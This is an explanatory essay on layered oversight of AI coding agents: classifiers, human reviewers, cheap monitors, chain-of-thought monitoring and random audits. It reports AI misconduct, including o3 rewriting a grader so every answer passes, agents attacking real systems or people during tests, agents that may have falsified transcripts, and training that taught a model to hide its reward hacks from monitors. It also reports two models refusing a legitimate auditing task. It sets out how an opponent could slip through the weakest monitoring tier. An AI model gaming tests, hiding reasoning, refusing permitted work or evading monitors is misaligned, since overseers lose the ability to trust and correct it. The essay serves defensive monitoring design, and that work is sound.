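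That same month, agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the attack on Hugging Face that METR later investigated. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. By September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company was monitoring every full session, including the chain of thought, as one of its safeguards for developing such models.

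#### Five levels in October

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, sets out a much longer cascade:

| Level | OpenAI's name for it |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Activation probes |
| Layer 1 | Model-based reviewer |
| Layer 2 | Investigative agent |
| Layer 3 | Automated investigation |
| Last | Human response |

OpenAI's March system used a strong model and people. The October system adds a cheaper tier below the model reviewer and two tiers of investigation between the reviewer and people. OpenAI says the purpose is to let responders step in before an incident escalates. The March system could do this only to a limited extent because it reviewed finished sessions.

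If the levels run in numerical order, a probe would first give the branch deletion a high score, perhaps while the agent was still writing the command. The reviewer model would then compare the command with the developer's request. An investigative agent could find out who owned the branches and whether a backup existed, and a broader automated investigation could search for other sessions where agents had done the same. A person would receive the case with most of the facts already collected, which matters when people's time is the scarcest resource.

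The probes may also compensate for a weakness in the reviewer, because they don't depend on the model writing its intentions down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than the previous model did, and that in tests it could sometimes evade monitors that read its chain of thought. It is less clear whether probes trained on known misbehaviour would recognize a model that hides its intentions.

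OpenAI's methods for checking the system include tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current traffic.

#### Monitoring customers' agents

Since releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI has also applied similar monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI says this takes significant compute. A set of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop suspicious activity automatically. OpenAI warned customers to expect some false alarms, including in long tasks and in work with no obvious connection to security.

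A customer who uses Astra through Codex can therefore have two checks on the agent. Auto-review, if the customer turns it on, examines requests to leave the sandbox, and the new monitoring also covers what the agent does inside it. That fills part of the gap that Trębacz and colleagues described in April.

### How the three arrangements compare

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | OpenAI's internal monitoring |
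|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared without a model | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, commands covered by narrow user rules | Anything the sandbox or the user's rules allow | Almost nothing |
| What the reviewing model reads | User's messages and agent's actions | Also results and the agent's visible updates | Whole session, including chain of thought |
| What can stop the agent | Reasoning stage | Sandbox and reviewer | In March, nothing before the session ended; from July, a monitor that can pause long sessions |
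| When a person takes over | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total | When the agent finds no safer path or reaches the limit on denials | When the automated levels pass on a serious case |
| Main changes since launch | More context, some refusals that consent can't override | New version in summer 2026 | Monitoring of running sessions, then probes and automated investigation |

Auto mode decides which actions can skip review by their type, while Auto-review decides by where they take effect. For example, Auto mode sends a command that starts a script to its classifier, which has to predict what the script will do. Codex can run the same script without review because the sandbox limits the damage whatever the script contains. The sandbox is therefore a better first tier for work that stays on one machine. Anthropic argues that sandboxes need a lot of maintenance because users have to configure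 each new capability, and that anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A team whose agents constantly use outside services would send far more than 7% of their actions to the reviewer.

The systems also differ in whether the monitor reads the agent's own account of what it is doing. Auto mode's classifier reads none of it, while OpenAI's internal monitor reads all of it, including the chain of thought. Each choice suits the monitor's purpose. Whether a single command should run depends mostly on what the command does and what the user wanted, and the agent's explanation can mislead the classifier. A monitor that looks for bad intentions across a whole session would lose some of its best evidence without the agent's reasoning. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary, because a harmful action can follow from innocent-looking reasoning and vice versa.

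In all three systems, a person is the last tier. If nobody is available to ask, auto mode ends the process. Similarly, under OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, users of ChatGPT or Codex may get a chance to review a paused action, but a task that a company runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops without review. A false alarm at the last tier can therefore stop an agent that is working overnight for the rest of the night.

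## What do human reviewers add?

Before auto mode, the only check on many of Claude Code's commands was a user who had to approve each one. Anthropic tested how well people do this job before it made auto mode the default, and reported in August 2026 that they did it very badly. Unusually, the study also shows how much a person adds to a model that checks the same actions.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

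Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with a coding agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that people approved, while people refused only 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

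| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or a person reading every prompt could stop a command, they would together have stopped 943. This would have raised recall only from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder than average for people.

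Letting people overrule the classifier could do much more harm. If commands had been blocked only when both the classifier and the person objected, recall would have been 13%. Recall would probably be higher in a real cascade, because someone who sees a classifier's warning should look more carefully than someone who sees another routine prompt, but the study didn't test this.

People also got worse as the prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

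With this many testers, the true rate for people like them is probably between 12% and 16%, so chance matters less than the artificial setting. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer connected to her company's live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also makes the product that outperformed the testers. A classifier that compares commands with the user's request should easily catch a clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task, but a bulk branch deletion may be harder to catch because it can follow from something the user did ask for. At launch, the classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's collection, compared with 11% here. Still, if careful owners caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

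### What users approve and refuse

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The high rate is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because if one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of actions.

Better evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach, but they evidently read them. A user reviews a plan once, it covers many actions, and she judges whether it matches what she wants, which she knows better than any monitor does.

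The refusals also give a rough estimate of how strongly a person's refusal indicates danger. If users refuse 3% of harmless prompts and 13.6% of dangerous ones, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. A flag from the classifier, with 89% recall and the 0.4% false positive rate measured at launch, has a ratio of about 220. These figures come from different settings, and many refusals are requests to do something another way, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly fiftyfold gap.

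Many users have stopped reviewing. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Without an automated monitor, these users would probably have no monitoring at all.

#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

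This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 260 auto mode sessions, both modes would have about six sessions with serious harm. Users also choose their mode, and those who do risky work may prefer to approve each step, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions would then look worse however well people reviewed them. Users may also have read, understood and approved some of the "unrequested" actions.

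#### Evidence from outside Anthropic

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents to public projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

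Yu and colleagues think that habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, because the reviewers also commented less. But the agents received updates during the study, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The study didn't measure code quality, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review, such as running a privileged command or reading a sensitive file. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%). This link remained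 after adjusting for how much they used agents, though it may still partly arise because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The results are self-reported and the sample was not representative, but they suggest that neither general carefulness nor knowledge of the risks is enough to make someone read permission prompts.

### Why people miss rare harm

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that used an artificial baggage screening task. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of cases contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

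The effect also seems to hold for experts doing their own jobs. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that only about 1% of all the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in the clinic, because only there did patients' health depend on the answers.

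Part of the effect is reasonable. When harm is rare, an ambiguous case is more likely to be harmless, so a sensible reviewer demands stronger evidence before raising an alarm, just as a well-set threshold rises when prevalence falls. This produces more misses and fewer false alarms. But people also miss rare targets for less justified reasons. They stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that the main cause is wandering attention.

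The size of the effect may not carry over to shell commands, because reading a command is a different task from searching an image. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* gives a rough comparison from a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command per session, missed 86%. But the players knew they were looking for threats, so prevalence is only one possible reason for the difference.

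#### What reduces the effect

Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before they could answer did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Filming them improved detection in general, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Having two people search gave mixed results.

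Planting known targets works better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven methods, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, though the bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit by spreading the planted targets through the task. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and told the students afterwards whether they had missed it. The students then found more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms.

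The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. In an experiment with two kinds of target, planting mostly helped people find whichever kind the researchers planted more often. Planting commands that steal passwords might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a bulk deletion. Planting is also not always the best use of reviewers' time. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

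Airports project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and assess screeners. A company could similarly plant staged harmful actions in its review queue, but only if earlier tiers had shortened the queue. After two automated tiers, the hypothetical company's reviewers receive about 2,085 actions a day, 4.1% of them harmful. Adding 137 staged cases would raise the harmful share to 10% and add about 11 hours of review. Reaching 10% in the original million actions would take about 111,000 staged cases.

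### When software decides who gets a second reader

The best case for human review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which software decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and the 7.2% that scored 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to reveal only after they had read the scan themselves.

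| | Software chose one or two readers | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled for more tests | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Compared with the standard procedure, the radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings instead of 2.4.

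The last row of the table comes from the trial's two-year follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). Cancers that appear between screenings are a good test of a screening programme because they include the ones it missed. The trial established that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse on this measure. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) goes further, reporting a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

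The software flagged about 1% of scans as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues credit this willingness to overrule the software with keeping false alarms low.

The radiologists in the trial were also shown the scores, partly to counter the prevalence effect. Radiologists should search a scan more thoroughly when they know that cancer is likely, and raise fewer false alarms when they know that it is unlikely. The results fit this idea, but the trial can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks on the images.

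MASAI is only a loose model for monitoring agents. The software never cleared a scan by itself, so at least one person read every scan, and people can't review a million actions a day. Cancer was also about 80 times as common among these women as harmful actions are in the company's traffic. The readers were specialists, most of whom read more than 5,000 scans a year, whereas permission prompts interrupt people who are busy with something else.

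### Which cases to give to people

The radiologists in MASAI and the testers in Anthropic's study did such different jobs that "human review" is hardly a useful name for both. People are most likely to help when they have few cases to review and many of those cases are real problems. The hypothetical company can arrange this by placing human review after its investigating agent. Reviewers would receive about 177 actions a day, 43% of them harmful, which is close to the prevalence of cancer in the laboratory session where radiologists missed only 12% of cancers. Eleven people could handle this workload at half an hour per case, whereas the company's original design needed 105 people at five minutes per case.

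Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to examine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. People readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but when the code looked plausible and passed its checks, they often missed the defect and remained confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. If an investigating agent ran a more specific test and showed the reviewer the failure, the defect would be easy to notice.

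Presenting the same information more clearly may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Reviewers can also miss a decisive fact that is already on the screen. In the browser game, the command that players missed most often ran a script with a familiar name. About two thirds of players approved it, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

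A better prompt includes the decisive fact. In the date library session, the prompt could tell the developer that the command will delete 14 branches on the shared server, nine of them created by colleagues, and ask whether she meant that. This would be clearer than asking her to approve a line of code that deletes every branch matching a pattern. She could answer in a few seconds, and she knows what she intended, whereas the classifier can only infer it. Asking about intent is also closer to how developers already supervise agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

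Cost still limits how often to ask a person, because a review is worth paying for only when a wrong block would cost more than the review. Reviewers also can't catch the 23 harmful actions a day that the company's automated tiers clear, because those actions never reach them.

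## Can a cheaper model judge a stronger agent?

One or more models usually judge a case before it reaches a person, and the cheapest of these models are much less capable than the agent. This is hard to avoid because companies mostly want to monitor their newest and most capable agents.

A weak monitor may not understand the actions it reviews. Suppose an agent changes four lines of code that manage a program's memory, and the change would let an outsider read other users' data. A small model could read all four lines and miss the flaw. The strongest model available is more likely to find it, but that may be the same model as the agent or a closely related one. If both learned in training to treat failing tests as obstacles to remove, the monitor may approve an edit that disables a failing test.

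Researchers call a model *trusted* if its developer is confident that it won't deliberately work against the people overseeing it, usually because it isn't capable enough to plan and hide this. A model is *untrusted* if the developer can't rule that out. Because the terms describe only intentions, a trusted model may still make many mistakes, and an untrusted one may never do anything wrong. In experiments with trusted monitors, such as those in *Back to Basics* (2026), weak models have caught some of a stronger agent's harmful actions, and they have caught more when given help finding the relevant parts of the agent's activity.

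How much the capability gap matters depends on the kind of harm. A monitor can flag an agent deleting colleagues' branches just by comparing the command with the developer's request, even if it couldn't update a date library itself. But spotting the flaw in the memory code takes almost as much skill as writing the code correctly. A cheap monitor is therefore likely to be better at judging whether an agent had permission than whether its work is sound, although the smallest models in Ray's tests failed even at judging permission.

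### How AI auditors did on labelled transcripts

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested auditors of very different strengths on the same transcripts. These came from MALT, a collection of transcripts of AI agents working on METR's benchmark tasks. In 2025, METR had people label some of them for misconduct, including reward hacking and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability).

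The auditors were GPT-5, the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. METR had used the first two in its original tests. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused the task. A different prompt might have solved this, but Hall and Thompson wanted to stay close to METR's. An operator who upgrades a monitor should therefore check that the new model still does the job and that the system doesn't treat a refusal as a clearance.

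At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program that graded its work. It rewrote the scoring function so that every answer would pass, and it described the plan in its chain of thought. The auditors missed some subtler cases, but all of them recognized this as reward hacking, so even a very small model can catch a blatant case that the agent has explained in writing.

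The sandbagging result is harder to interpret because, in most of these cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

#### The price of catching the last few

Hall and Thompson also found that false alarms increased as they tried to catch a larger share of the misconduct. A simple model shows how steep the increase can be. Suppose an auditor's scores for good and bad sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that it catches 80% of bad sessions at a false positive rate of 5%. The hypothetical company has about 9,000 sessions a day. If 100 of them contain serious misconduct, close to the 1.1% that Transluce found across all its sessions, lowering the threshold has these effects:

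| Recall | False positive rate | Bad sessions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 445 |
| 95% | 20% | 95 | 1,780 |
| 99% | 44% | 99 | 3,900 |

Raising the share of bad sessions caught from 80% to 95% adds about 90 false alarms for each extra one caught, and going from 95% to 99% adds about 530. A better auditor moves the curves apart and reduces the false alarms in every row, but catching the last few bad sessions still adds the most false alarms per catch.

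Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not yet practical where it is important to catch almost everything, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An auditor can do this even if it makes many mistakes, as long as the company knows its error rates:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

With the threshold in the first row, the auditor flags 525 of the 9,000 sessions, or 5.83%, from which the company would correctly estimate a prevalence of 1.1%. But if it believed the false positive rate was 4% when it was really 5%, it would estimate 2.4%. When misconduct is this rare, the estimate is accurate only if the company knows the false positive rate precisely.

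### When capability is not the obstacle

A monitor can also fail because nobody has told it what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on cases for which the best possible accuracy was known. Where the evidence was enough for a perfect score, the models fell 39 percentage points short on average. The shortfall ranged from 30 to 49 points and showed no clear link to general capability, although a test of nine models could only have revealed a strong link.

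A 20-line program that only checked set membership got a perfect score on these cases. Giving the language models a procedure for the comparison raised the average accuracy of seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. The remaining 16 points are unexplained, and a lack of capability may account for some of them. A company whose cheap monitor misses too much should still try better instructions before it pays for a bigger model. If the comparison is mechanical, a static check can do it for almost nothing.

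Training can also narrow the gap between small and large models. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and uncover behaviours that researchers had planted in those models' instructions. After training, its investigations scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

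Rosu and Wang's first two attempts at a reward failed. Haiku learned to make up alarming findings, or to state conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. To keep false positives low, Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing planted in them. These made up half of the training in the best version. Questioning a model before its release is different from judging a shell command, so the result may not carry over. But a monitor trained only on harmful actions could easily learn to report harm where there is none, as Haiku did.

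### What the monitor should see

Giving a monitor more information can make it perform worse. In four incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

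*Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an AI monitor that reviewed Claude's actions in transcripts of real break-ins. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when given Claude's reasoning, and about 50% when given only the tool calls and their results. In its reasoning, Claude treated the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A monitor that flagged half of all actions in ordinary traffic would be useless, but 1% is far too low for real break-ins.

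An agent can mislead a monitor without intending to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in reruns the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent, so a monitor from a different developer may accept the same bad justification.

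Leaving out the agent's reasoning helps when the monitor has to judge what an action does and whether the user allowed it, because the agent's explanation can't change either. Auto mode's classifier, for example, doesn't see the agent's reasoning. Leaving it out hurts when the explanation is the main evidence. Belenky and colleagues' reward hacking detector caught 83% of hacks with the agents' messages and 9% without them. The monitor should nearly always see the user's messages, since without them it can't distinguish a requested deletion from an unrequested one.

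An operator with enough compute for two passes can have the monitor score each action once without the agent's reasoning and once with it, and escalate the action if either score is high. Showing the monitor the reasoning can then only add escalations. If each pass flags 5% of harmless actions, the two together flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their errors overlap, so the next tier needs capacity for the extra cases.

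#### Extracting the relevant parts

Long sessions cause a different problem, because a weak model can lose track of the one passage that matters. The operator can split the work into two steps, one that picks out the passages relevant to an action and another that judges them. If the first step reduces a 20,000-token session to 1,000 tokens, the judge reads a twentieth as much, and the operator may be able to afford a stronger model for that step.

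The extraction may leave out something the judge needs. Suppose the developer wrote an hour earlier that she wanted to delete only the branches on her laptop. If a weak model drops that sentence, the judge has no sign that anything is missing, and the deletion may look authorized. It is safer to copy the user's messages, the exact command and its destination into every extract automatically, and let the model select only from the rest.

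Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how well a simple extraction rule can scale. Its original search of about 141,000 transcripts relied on an AI agent and overlooked a group of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, including one of the four incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged, and found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

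A search for IP addresses does not require understanding what the agent was doing, and reasoning about simulations cannot change whether it finds a match. It worked here because Anthropic knew what to look for. Four known incidents are also too few to establish the cascade's recall.

### Depending on the chain of thought

Despite its dangers, an agent's written reasoning often allows a weak model to judge a strong one. The o3 transcript was easy to judge because o3 had explained in plain words what its code would do. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors reading the chain of thought did better than those seeing only actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

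In May 2026, AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked but depended on properties of current models that might not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that by December, AISI's tests showed many of these properties weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

#### Reasoning that never appears in writing

A chain of thought is only informative if the model needs to write its reasoning down. In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning when their *perplexity* is lower, meaning that they predict text better after their initial training. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026)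 collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable, so ordinary progress tends to make the chain of thought less informative even if nobody wants that.

The change can be abrupt. AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Deciding to delete some branches takes far less thought, so an agent could make that decision without writing about it. A cheap tier that depends on the chain of thought would miss such an action unless the command itself looked suspicious.

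#### Reasoning that the model can edit

The other property is *controllability*, how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models could barely do this, and that *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, reduced the ability. Less reassuringly, Wang and colleagues had found by November that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) found that training on 240 or fewer examples raised average controllability in four models from 2.9% to 8.8%.

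AISI also found that recent models control their reasoning better, though they still struggle to sustain that control over tens of thousands of words. Its tests explicitly instructed models to control their reasoning, so they don't show how often a model would do so unprompted. Wang and colleagues likewise call both properties imperfect proxies, since a model that could leave something out may still write it down, but they expect the chain of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. AISI found that recent models also got past monitors that read only actions more often than earlier models did, so those monitors are not a complete alternative.

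Training can remove evidence from the chain of thought without anyone instructing the model to hide it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety report on a Gemini 4 model. In a small training run where the process that assigned rewards could see the model's reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words related to hacking became 61% less common, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before.

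If a cheap tier had caught exactly the hacks the model mentioned, its recall would have fallen from 89% to 64% over that run. Its operator would also have seen fewer flags and might have concluded that the model was behaving better. Recall measured on one version of an agent is therefore a poor guide to recall on the next, even if the monitor and its threshold stay the same.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's final output. The reward doesn't come from a monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one. The method was tested on three models whose chains of thought had been deliberately made less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. Only a company that can train the agent can do this. A customer who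 rents the agent can't change its chain of thought, and many providers show customers only part of it. Activation probes don't depend on what the model writes, but they also require access to the model.

### Should the newest model watch itself?

When OpenAI announced in March that GPT-5.4 Thinking was monitoring its internal coding agents, critics objected that developers monitor a model because they don't fully trust it, so it makes little sense to rely on the same model to report its own misconduct. If it were scheming, it could choose not to report it.

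OpenAI accepted that this was a real concern and that it would have to watch for collusion. But it still thought that, on balance, its most capable models were the best choice for the main monitors, partly because most of the misconduct it had seen came from agents that were too determined to finish their tasks. It added that several monitors, including older models, read each session.

The argument about motives is reasonable, since an agent that breaks rules to finish a coding task has no obvious reason to protect another agent when its own task is to find broken rules. But a monitor can fail without any motive to protect the agent, as it did when it accepted Claude's reasoning about the simulation. METR's analysis agents had a similar weakness, as they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they examined. Hall and Thompson also quote METR's admission that its investigation was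 not robust to deception by the analysis agents.

Adding older monitors helps because an older model is less likely to collude with the newest one and may not share all its mistakes. But older monitors aren't necessarily cheap, because newer models often cost less to run than older ones of similar ability. A company may therefore pay more for a worse monitor. Small versions of a new model are cheap, but developers often train them on the large version's outputs. They may inherit its faults, so a small model from the same family isn't automatically trustworthy.

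It also matters who settles disagreements between the monitors. Suppose an older model flags 180 of the company's 9,000 daily sessions, and the newest model reviews those flags and upholds 60. If the company closes the other 120 without further review, the newest model can overrule any flag, and the older one provides no protection if the newest model covers for itself. Having people review all 120 would take 60 hours a day at half an hour each. The company could instead send them only the sessions in which the agent did something irreversible, plus a random sample of the rest.

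## What changes when someone aims for the gaps between tiers?

A model that dismisses flags to protect another model is probably not the most common kind of opponent. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it may be overeager, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions an attacker planted in something it read, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to overeagerness and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both. In March 2026 it wrote that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. METR later estimated that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified parts of some transcripts, so a designer should at least plan for the possibility.

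Blocking the action is the right response in all four cases. But unlike an agent that deletes the wrong branches by accident, an attacker or an agent with its own aims might choose a command because a monitor is likely to miss it. This makes a cascade's measured error rates a poor guide to how well it will do against them.

### Average and worst-case recall

Suppose the hypothetical company's harmful test actions fall into 20 equally common kinds, and tier 1 catches 95% of them overall. It might miss 5% of every kind, or it might catch everything in 19 kinds and clear every action of the twentieth. If accidents are spread evenly over the 20 kinds, 5% get past tier 1 either way. But someone who knows about the twentieth kind, and can achieve their purpose with it, will get past a tier 1 of the second sort every time, and tier 2 can't catch them because it never receives those actions. That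 tier 1 has an average recall of 95% but a *worst-case recall*, the lowest recall on any action the opponent could choose, of zero.

An opponent needs to get past only the weakest tier that can clear a case. When the company blocks only what every tier flags, any tier can clear a case, so adding a third tier to reduce false alarms also adds a third way through. A spending cap that can block payments but can't approve them doesn't add a way through. In auto mode, the list of safe tools and the user's own rules can give an action final clearance, just as the classifier can, so they need as much scrutiny.

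Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in 2025 that if an attacker can get the weak model in a two-stage classifier to rate a prompt harmless with high confidence, the prompt will never reach the strong model. They added that a first stage only slightly worse on ordinary test data could still give an attacker a significant advantage if attacks on it are easier to find. In the example, a tier that missed one whole kind of harm would lose only five points of average recall, which a developer might accept in exchange for a tenfold saving.

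An opponent rarely knows the weak spot in advance, and looking for it is risky. Someone who tried the 20 kinds in random order would trigger nine or ten flags on average before finding the one that tier 1 clears. How much protection this gives depends on what happens after a flag, because an opponent who is only refused can keep trying.

### How many cleared actions to audit

A *random audit* is an expensive check of a randomly chosen case that a cheap tier has cleared. It can catch an opponent even after they have found the weak spot. To work out how many audits are enough, the company can draw on *inspection games*, which are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to arms control studies in the 1960s.

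Ticket inspection on public transport is a simpler case. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that a passenger who cares only about money has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that chance is 1 in 20.

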